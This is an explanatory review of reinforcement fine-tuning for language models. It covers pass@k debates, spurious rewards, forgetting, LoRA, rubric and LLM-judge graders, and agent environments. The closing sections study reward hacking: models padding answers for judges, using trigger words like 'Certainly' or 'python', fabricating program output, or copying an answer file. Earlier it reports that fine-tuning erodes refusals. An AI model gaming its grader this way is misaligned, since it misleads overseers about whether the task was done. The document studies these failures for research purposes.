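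Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 attempts per prompt instead of eight helped only slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A model trained by distillation, meaning SFT on a stronger model's solutions, did better than the base model at every k. Those solutions contained methods that the smaller model would not have found on its own.

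Which of the two measures matters depends on whether the user can recognise the right answer. A company that feeds one renewal date per contract into a calendar should prefer the tuned model. A programmer with a thorough set of tests might do better with the base model, because they can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes.

### Longer training and rarer solutions

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty multiplies existing probabilities, so in theory training never produces a solution that the original model had no chance of producing. But a solution with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 256 attempts. If training raised its probability to one in two, the user would in practice have gained a new ability. The reward can't reinforce such a solution directly, because no rollout contains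 it. Training on easier problems that need some of the same steps might still make it more likely.

Researchers at Nvidia tested this with much longer training in *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model on a wider mix of tasks, with a KL penalty and a reference model that they periodically replaced. The trained model did better than the original over a wide range of k and solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. The original had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base model's abilities, by training it on a planned sequence of tasks.

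Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their 2025 result. The run in the table used 128 prompts per step and eight attempts per prompt, or about 460,000 rollouts in 450 steps. In his December 2026 lecture, Lambert reports that Reflection AI used more than 100 million rollouts for its model Beam, and that RL now generally takes more computing than pretraining. The 2025 result is weak evidence about the largest models, but good evidence about short runs on small models, which are the kind a company tuning for one task is likely to do.

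In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what RL does to individual solutions. They used chess because a position has a limited number of legal moves, so they could measure the probability of each one before and after training. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models with GRPO on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

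The effect of RL only moderately resembled lowering the temperature, which suggests that RL did more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 rose throughout while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

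The chess result is compatible with that of Yue and colleagues. The chess study treats a move with a probability of 4% as nearly absent, but such a move has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 256. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after SFT mainly sharpened the model. This is better evidence of widening than the chess result, but 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the losses that Yue and colleagues found at 256.

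### How much depends on pretraining

Researchers agree more widely that RL works better on a stronger starting model. In the chess experiments, a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, closely predicted its accuracy after RL. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens into pretraining.

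The same study also tested how to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and RL. With a small budget, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. As the budget grows, more pretraining brings smaller gains, and the best share for RL rises. For a model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter limit for some basic skills, such as combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step. In models with 8 billion parameters, the simplest form of this skill began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. Fine-tuning could not add such skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. The paper recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining.

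### Random rewards that raised scores

Higher scores after RL do not always mean that the model learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Random rewards often did not raise the scores of models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

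Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far one set of rollouts can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average, since every response is as likely to be pushed up as down. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token whose probability is 0.85. With the usual limit of 20%, the clipping range runs from 0.68 to 1.02. If random updates take the probability below 0.68, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up, so the token tends to recover. The upper limit has no effect, because a probability can't reach 1.02. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely, which strengthens the model's existing behavior.

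Qwen2.5-Math often wrote code as part of its reasoning without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random or otherwise uninformative rewards. If such responses are more often right, the score goes up even though the reward contains no information about correctness.

### Problems the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems and their solutions in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The related model Qwen2.5-7B, given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the rest of a question about powers of 2 and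 answered it correctly. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

They then generated random arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Answers often had many decimal places, so the reward depended on how close the model came to the right number. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none, and rewarding errors quickly ruined its performance. With accurate rewards, the model's average score exceeded the best score that the untrained model had reached in 16 attempts, though Llama 3.1 8B did not achieve this. The Qwen result supports the view that RL can extend what a model does.

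The memorisation is hard to dispute, but the experiment does not prove that it caused the gains from random rewards. Random arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and the model's habits may be less useful for the arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists three competing explanations: clipping that strengthens the habit of writing code, memorised test problems, and the general strength of the starting model. The last comes from a study that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and concluded that the effect of clipping was too small to explain them. The review leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

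*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo 2 on meaningless strings of tokens. The strings appeared either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. Results differed sharply between the two conditions, which suggests that the instruction alone can draw out useful behaviour for random updates to reinforce.

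### What a claimed improvement has to beat

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues used the standard chat format than when they gave it the bare problem. Much of its apparent improvement from RL only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format.

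Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in most of the seven popular RL papers they examined, including *Spurious Rewards*. The papers reported lower scores for the starting models than the models' developers or standardised tests did. In several cases, the model after RL scored lower than the starting model did under a proper test. Better formatting, a suitable temperature, enough space for the answer or a few worked examples in the prompt could have produced the same gains without training. The Llama experiment on disease genes had a similar problem.

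A claim that RL improved a model's reasoning therefore needs a comparison with the starting model at its best, not just with the first prompt tried. It also needs test problems newer than the model. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, according to *Checking the Checkers*. A control run with random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on the grader, and repeating the experiment on a second family of models would show whether the result is specific to the first. A gain from better formatting is still useful to a company that only wants more correct renewal dates, but the company could get it much more cheaply by changing the prompt.

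### When RL helps after supervised fine-tuning

Many developers use SFT first and then decide whether RL is worth adding. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* examined this choice for structured generation, where the output has to follow a set form. After controlling for the difficulty of the examples, the study found that having room for improvement after SFT was not enough by itself for RL to bring large gains.

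One possible reason is that GRPO gets a training signal only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. Suppose a model scores 40% on each of two tasks, which leaves 60 points of headroom on both. On the first, it has a 40% chance of success on every example, so 98% of groups of eight attempts give a signal. On the second, it always succeeds on 40% of the examples and always fails on the rest, so no group gives a signal and the model has nothing to learn from.

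Pass@k distinguishes the two. With eight attempts, the model solves 98% of the examples in the first task but still only 40% in the second. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher pass@k after it, and suggests using the measure to predict whether RL will help. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026), which studies models that interpret medical images, gives similar advice. In its experiments, RL mainly made the model choose answers it could already produce, while a large round of SFT on medical data raised pass@k. A developer whose model almost never succeeds would therefore do better to start with SFT on good examples.

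RL can also repair some of the damage from SFT. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) studied reasoning on problems unlike those in the training data. SFT reduced this ability, and RL restored it unless SFT had been too short or too long. DeepSeek-R1's AIME score similarly fell after SFT and recovered with RL.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) considers several theories of why RL improves on training on examples. The best-supported theory is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can then learn to check from relatively little data, and RL only has to search among the models that would satisfy this simple checker. The theory predicts a smaller benefit from RL on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

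### Why RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Training on a new task can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the damage from SFT and RL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and tests of general knowledge and programming. At the same level of skill on the new task, RL left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* similarly found average losses of four to eight points from SFT and almost none from RL.

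The RL runs had no KL penalty, so something else kept the model close to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. It answers with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 50%, "0" a probability of 10%, and the odd digits the remaining 40%. RL can eliminate wrong answers by removing the odd digits and scaling up "4" to 83% and "0" to 17%. SFT on examples that label every even digit "0" has to move all the probability to "0". Both networks are then always right, but the KL divergence from the original is −log 0.6, or 0.51, after RL and −log 0.1, or 2.30, after SFT. The researchers prove that in a simplified setting, the policy gradient ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one.

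KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method had trained it. When averaged over the original model's outputs, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The version in the example explained 93% in the small network. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor.

Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers gave the small network SFT examples chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with RL. They also trained the language model only on its own correct answers, sampling new ones as it changed, and it forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. The model therefore keeps its old skills because it learns from its current attempts instead of someone else's text, not because it learns from failures.

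A model that learns from its own attempts stays near what it already does. This protects its old skills but makes solutions far from its current behavior hard to find, which helps explain the results on new abilities. The protection is incomplete, as Tülu 3's losses in runs with a weak KL penalty showed. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they don't know why a larger divergence on one task harms performance on others.

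### How few weights the training needs

RL can also work while training only a tiny number of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each table of weights, or matrix. The new matrix is

W′ = W + γBA

where W is the original, γ is a fixed number, and B and A are two thin matrices. Their width is called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 1, B and A contain only 8,192 between them.

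Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH with RL. LoRA did as well as training all 8 billion weights, even at rank 1, where it trained only about 3 million. With SFT, LoRA matched full training on small and medium-sized data sets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what the added weights could hold.

The difference makes sense given how little information a reward contains. A pass/fail grade contains at most one bit, and less if the model nearly always passes or fails, while an example answer for SFT contains some information in every token. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its grades contained at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the rank-1 addition. R1-Zero likewise received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million rollouts, and the company predicts that LoRA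 could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

LoRA reduces the computing needed for RFT to about 67% of what full training uses, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments. A provider can also keep one copy of the original model on a server and load a different small addition for each customer. But LoRA did worse when the researchers applied it only to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and it needed a learning rate (the size of each update) about ten times that of full training.

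Training a small number of weights can still change a model's behaviour substantially. The 3 million weights trained in the Llama experiment affect every token the model writes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends much more on changes in a model's output than on changes in its weights.

### Safety behaviour after ordinary tuning

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from post-training, and further tuning can weaken it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues used SFT to tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Both models then complied with more harmful requests, although nothing in the data was meant to make them less safe. He, Xia and Henderson found the effect again in *What is in Your "Safe" Data?*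 (2024) and showed that some harmless examples, particularly lists and mathematics questions, do much more damage than others. Screening the training data for harmful content, as OpenAI did before each RFT job, can't prevent this kind of loss.

Those experiments used SFT, and RL might be safer because it affects other skills less. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* can't confirm this, because none of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The Tülu 3 scores provide some direct evidence. RLVR lowered the models' safety scores slightly, though by much less than the DPO stage before it.

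## Grading work that has no single right answer

Most experiments on what RFT adds to a model used tasks with answers that a program can check, but much work has no single right answer. Two good summaries of a contract may have no sentences in common, and two good fixes for a bug may change different files. In 2025 and 2026, developers extended RFT to such work by having a language model judge the answers, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. They also built environments where the model works with tools and the grader examines the result.

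### What string matching misses

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) works through a medical example. The model reads a patient description and a question, and has to reply with one phrase, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI tuned o4-mini on 100 questions from a public collection and tested it on another 100.

Its first grader compared strings. An exact match with the reference answer counted for 15% of the score, and the overlap between the two sets of words for the other 85%. Only 16 of o4-mini's first 100 answers matched exactly, and the partial scores often had little to do with medicine:

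| Reference answer | Model's answer | Score | Medical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gall stone ileus | gallstone ileus | 0.82 | The same condition |
| carotid doppler | carotid duplex ultrasound | 0.55 | A duplex scan includes a Doppler scan |
| pituitary adenoma | hypopituitarism | 0.48 | A tumour and a hormone deficiency |
| acute rheumatic fever | acute rheumatic fever due to group a streptococcal pharyngitis mediated by type ii hypersensitivity | 0.85 | Right, but far more than one phrase |

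The duplex scan scored only seven points more than a different disease with a similar name. The last answer's extra words lost it only the bonus for an exact match, because the overlap measure gives full marks to any answer that contains all the words of the reference. When OpenAI trained o4-mini with this grader, the reward did not rise.

### A language model as judge

OpenAI then used GPT-4.1 as the grader. It received the reference answer, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and returned a score from 0 to 1 with its reasoning. The guide assigned 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for a disease in the same family, 0.15 for an exact match and 0.15 for shared words. A wrong diagnosis from the right family could therefore earn 0.5 if it shared a word with the reference answer.

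OpenAI recommends that developers test a judge before training on its scores, by collecting answers that experts have already ranked and checking that the scores put them in the same order. In the medical example, OpenAI used its model o3 in place of experts and revised the guide until the scores matched o3's assessment of which answers were better. This check covered only answers from the untuned model. During training, o4-mini began to pad its phrases with synonyms, doses and treatment plans, which sometimes raised its score by 20 to 30 points without making its answers medically better.

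The second guide sorts answers into six levels, including 1.00 for the same concept, 0.45 for the wrong type of the right disease, and 0 for something unrelated. The score is 0.9 times the level plus 0.1 times the string similarity between the answer and the reference. In one example, the reference is beta-thalassemia major, a severe blood disorder, and the model answers beta-thalassemia minor, which is usually harmless. The strings are 83% similar, but the level is only 0.45, so the score is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.488.

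These rules look like a computer program, but the judge reads them as text and has to estimate string similarity instead of calculating it. The guide is also inconsistent, because it subtracts 0.05 when an answer omits an important word such as "acute", but doesn't apply that deduction in its example of "pancreatitis" for "acute pancreatitis".

After tuning with the second judge, o4-mini's average score on the test questions rose from 67% to 72%, compared with 68% for o3. The score is an average grade from the same judge that supplied the reward, though OpenAI calls the increase a gain in accuracy. The increase is also small for a test of 100 questions, since o3's three runs ranged from 65% to 71%. The tuned model used about four times as many reasoning tokens per question as before. Both it and o3 scored zero on some of the same questions, which made OpenAI suspect that some reference answers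 were wrong.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A phrase can be right or nearly right, but a page of medical advice can be good in one respect and dangerous in another. HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations, deals with this by breaking the judgement into about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same idea for training. Each question has its own rubric, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is

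r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A "pitfall", meaning a mistake that the answer should avoid, had a weight of 0.9. An answer checker is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose the task is to summarise the contract that renews on 1 March 2027, and the model writes a summary that says nothing about how to cancel:

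| Criterion | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 March 2027 as the renewal date | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains that cancelling takes sixty days' notice | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Names the software that the contract covers | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that the contract ends by itself | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A summary with only the renewal date wrong would earn 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, which is not much lower even though the mistake is far worse. A blank page earns 0.31 because it avoids the pitfall, while a summary that explains the notice period correctly but fails the other three criteria earns 0.24. In a group containing both, GRPO would favour the blank page.

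The researchers also tried a version without fixed weights, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10.

### How well rubric rewards worked

Clinicians are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write the rubrics from reference answers, typically with seven or eight criteria per question. They did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their method fits what OpenAI means by RFT, though they do not use the term.

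The version with a single mark did best. It scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7% higher on the science test GPQA Diamond, than a model trained on marks from a judge with no rubric. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well. The HealthBench figure is weaker evidence because GPT-4o mini also graded that test. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so its score hardly depends on a judge.

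A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge alone | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
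| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Judge with a clinicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whatever the format. The paper describes even the weakest rubric as significantly better than a reference answer, but its table shows a difference of 0.3 points. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did as well as the clinicians' rubrics, which matters for cost.

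The weights made little difference. Removing the categories raised the score from 37.2% with the full rubric to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls had no effect. Only cutting the rubric to its essential criteria lowered the score, to 34.9%. Rubrics also made it possible to use cheaper judges. A model trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 4.7 points higher when the judge had a rubric, the largest gain for any judge tested.

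### Rubrics alongside software tests

Rubrics are also useful where a checker exists, because a checker grades only the outcome. A coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs to complete a task) gets full marks if the tests pass, even if it tried to open files that don't exist and repeated the same search ten times before fixing the bug.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, combined the two. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, a judge scored them on four equally weighted criteria, and the agent carried out the best one. The criteria were following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The researchers kept only attempts whose finished code passed the tests, collected 500 of them, and ran SFT on those. Their "RFT" therefore means rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and they leave using rubrics in reinforcement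 learning to later work.

Before this training, the 36-billion-parameter model solved 28.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. Training on attempts selected by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. Adding the judge raised it to 39.3% with three proposals per step and 42.6% with five. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the gain from 36.6% to 39.3% could be luck, but all four versions trained with a judge did better than the one trained with tests alone. The agents also finished in slightly fewer steps.

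The judge solved only 43% of the tasks itself, but training with it raised a stronger agent's score from 48.0% to 50.6%. Training with tests alone lowered that agent's score to 46.8%. But the judge had the correct fix for every bug, so some of the improvement probably came from this information and not from the criteria.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a similar result in reinforcement learning, where using checkers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise unsound steps in mathematics, which could help with the faulty reasoning that Yue and Qu found behind correct answers in geometry.

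### When two gradings disagree

A judge may give the same answer different scores on different occasions, and GRPO can magnify the difference. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The last has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If a second grading changes only the last score, to 0.5, that answer's advantage becomes −1.73 and the others' becomes +0.58, so the update pushes every answer in the opposite direction.

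*SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to filter out updates that depend on this kind of chance. Before training, the judge grades a large collection of saved answers twice. The differences show how far a second grading typically moves the advantages in a group, which gives a range of plausible values for new groups. During training, the judge grades each group only once. The software then tests whether the update would point in roughly the same direction for every set of advantages in the range. If the update fails, the software either weakens it until it passes or skips the group. A separate set of saved answers determines how strict the test is.

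For the model Qwen3.5-4B, a second grading would have reversed 4.7% of the updates that SetGRPO accepted, compared with 15.4% when the researchers skipped the same number of groups at random. The average score on ten benchmarks of medicine, writing and instruction following was 60.3% with SetGRPO, 58.7% with the best rival method and 55.4% with ordinary GRPO. Each training step with SetGRPO took 103 seconds instead of 82.

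The method deals only with random error. A judge that always overrates long answers will overrate them in both gradings, so the scores agree and the update passes the test.

### One environment for testing and training

Judges and rubrics can grade text, but an agent's task is often to change something else. Suppose an agent has a folder of 300 contracts, a search tool and a calendar, and must add every renewal due in 2027 to the calendar. When it stops, a grader compares the calendar with the correct dates. The task, folder, tools and grader make up an environment.

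Each run produces a score and a record of what the agent did. A developer can average the scores to evaluate the agent or pass them to GRPO to train it. The best records can also serve as examples for SFT. The developer can also use the scores to improve the agent without changing its weights. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a customer support agent's rubric score rose from 0.60 to 0.92 after changes to its prompt, written instructions and tools.

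The same environment can serve all these purposes only if different programs can run it. Verifiers, an open-source library from Prime Intellect, provides a common format in which each environment is a Python package containing the tasks, the code that runs the exchange between the model and its tools, and the functions that score the result. The package connects to the model through a standard interface, so it can be used to test a commercial model over the internet or train an open one. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) presents such packages as a way for ordinary software teams to do research on their own models. Prime Intellect's training software supports them directly, as its *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* explains.

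Developers can also use environments to adapt a model to a new kind of work. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how the company took a model trained for programming and trained it further in an Excel environment, where it learned to work with spreadsheets.

### Why long tasks are costly

A model can answer a mathematics problem in a single message. An agent has to act, wait for the result and act again, sometimes hundreds of times. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces a chart from Microsoft AI of one million rollouts from one day of a production run:

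| Type of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. If every step had to wait 93 minutes for its rollouts, which is the median rollout time, a run of that length would take about 22 months. The real wait would be longer, because a step that needs all its rollouts has to wait for the slowest one.

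Large training runs avoid the wait by generating rollouts and updating weights at the same time on separate processors. In the largest job described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), 4,096 of 4,864 chips only generated rollouts. But many rollouts then come from outdated weights, so the probability ratio in GRPO has to correct for a larger difference. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour (2026) measured a simpler setup that replayed ordinary cloud requests and waited for every batch. Generating the rollouts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the responses were longer.

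More turns require more computation because the model needs the whole history at each one. Servers store earlier calculations to avoid repeating them, and Microsoft AI could reuse 97% to 98% of them in its production runs. It also saved computation by attempting each task 16 times before running a full set of 128 attempts. If the success rate in the first 16 was too high or too low, the software dropped the task because the model would have learned little from it.

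Another way to control the cost is to cut attempts short. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, uses 32 tasks with eight attempts each per update and stops any attempt after an hour. More than half of the software engineering rollouts in Microsoft AI's chart took longer than that. *Maco-RL* also allows up to ten minutes to grade one software task.

A run of 93 minutes and 249 turns may produce only a pass or a fail from a set of software tests. A judge that scores individual steps would provide more detail, but it would have to read the long record, which takes even more computing.

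### Wider coverage gives a model more to exploit

A richer grader can score more kinds of work, but it also has more weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training. If the calendar agent could only write a date, it would have to produce the right one, or at least one the checker accepts. Because it can also search a folder, it may find the file of correct dates and get full marks by copying the answer.

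The problem is harder to see with rubrics. In the *SetGRPO* experiments, rubric training raised Qwen3.5-9B's HealthBench score from 40.9% to 73.9%, while OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 59.8%. But on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, the same training added 3.1 and 0.3 points, and the model remained about 17 points behind o3 on both. Ordinary GRPO with rubrics produced the same pattern.

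Some of this is to be expected, because HealthBench also measures how completely and clearly a model explains things, which multiple-choice questions don't. But a model could also gain many points by learning to mention whatever usually earns credit on medical rubrics, whether or not it suits the patient. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but a doctor who read a sample of the answers could probably tell.

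## Models that learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task

A flaw in a grader does more harm in training than in testing, because the model can learn to exploit it. Researchers have measured this kind of reward hacking mostly in coding and agent tasks. It can change how a model behaves outside the task, and careless penalties can make it harder to detect.

### When a third of the rewarded answers are wrong

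Suppose a model finds the right renewal date in 10% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so the model scores 14.5% instead of 10%. That score is still usable in an eval. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it, since (14.5 − 5)/0.95 = 10, and a better model will still score higher if the grader has the same error rate for both.

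In training, 45 of the 145 rewarded answers, or 31%, are wrong, and they get the same reward as the right ones. On an easier task, where the model was right half the time, only about 5% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. A weak grader therefore does the most damage on tasks where the model rarely succeeds, which are often the ones where a developer most wants it to improve.

The effect on training depends on whether the 45 wrong answers have anything in common. If the grader accepts wrong answers at random, each one has a 5% chance of a reward, while a right answer always gets one. Training then still favours right answers almost as strongly as with a perfect grader.

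Now suppose that all 45 come from one trick, such as quoting the renewal clause without working out a date, and that the grader always accepts it. The other 955 attempts are genuine, and 100 of them (10.5%) succeed. The average reward over all attempts is 0.145, so the trick has an advantage of +0.855 before any division by the standard deviation, while genuine attempts have an average advantage of −0.04. Each update makes the trick more common and genuine attempts less common, even though right answers outnumbered uses of the trick by more than two to one at the start.

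The trick is also easier to repeat because it is the same for every contract, while a right answer depends on the particular contract's start date and term. Every contract in the training set therefore reinforces the trick. Genuine attempts may improve too, but if the trick spreads faster, the score will approach 100% while the true success rate falls towards zero. By then nearly every attempt earns the reward, so GRPO has no differences within a group to learn from, and training can't remove the trick.

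### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that in one comparison on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If that checker graded a model that is right 10% of the time, 78% of the rewarded answers would be wrong.

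*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a rule for random grading errors based on J, the share of right answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is 0.95 for the grader in the contract example and about 0.50 for the language model on MATH-500. If J is above zero, errors mostly slow training down. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. At the same J, wrongly accepting answers tends to do more harm than wrongly rejecting them. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 when it was trained with an accurate grader.

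Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so the rule is only a rough guide.

It fails altogether when a model can learn to cause the grader's errors. To study this, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built graders with deliberate faults. They trained two small models to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can check exactly, so they could track the true success rate alongside the one the faulty grader reported. With an accurate grader, the models improved from about 20% to about 90%.

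One faulty grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with the word and then usually did the arithmetic properly, but its true success rate stopped improving at 64%. Another grader accepted any response containing "python". The model learned to write a program it couldn't run, make up the output and give that number as its answer. For the sum above, it answered −33.05 instead of 79.637. Its success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the accurate grader.

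The two words had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would have under an accurate grader. If those responses are better than average, rewarding the trigger stalls progress, but the model keeps the skill. If they are worse than average and already common, the model loses the skill. A rare trigger that appears with bad answers usually disappears before the model can exploit it.

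The grader's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. In one version, the grader accepted any number within a certain distance of the right one, and training stalled. The researchers then had the grader accept only the half of that range above the right number, or only the half below it. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, probably because it rewarded the model for guessing consistently too high or too low.

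Graders that wrongly rejected right answers did much less harm. When a grader rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, though with a delay.

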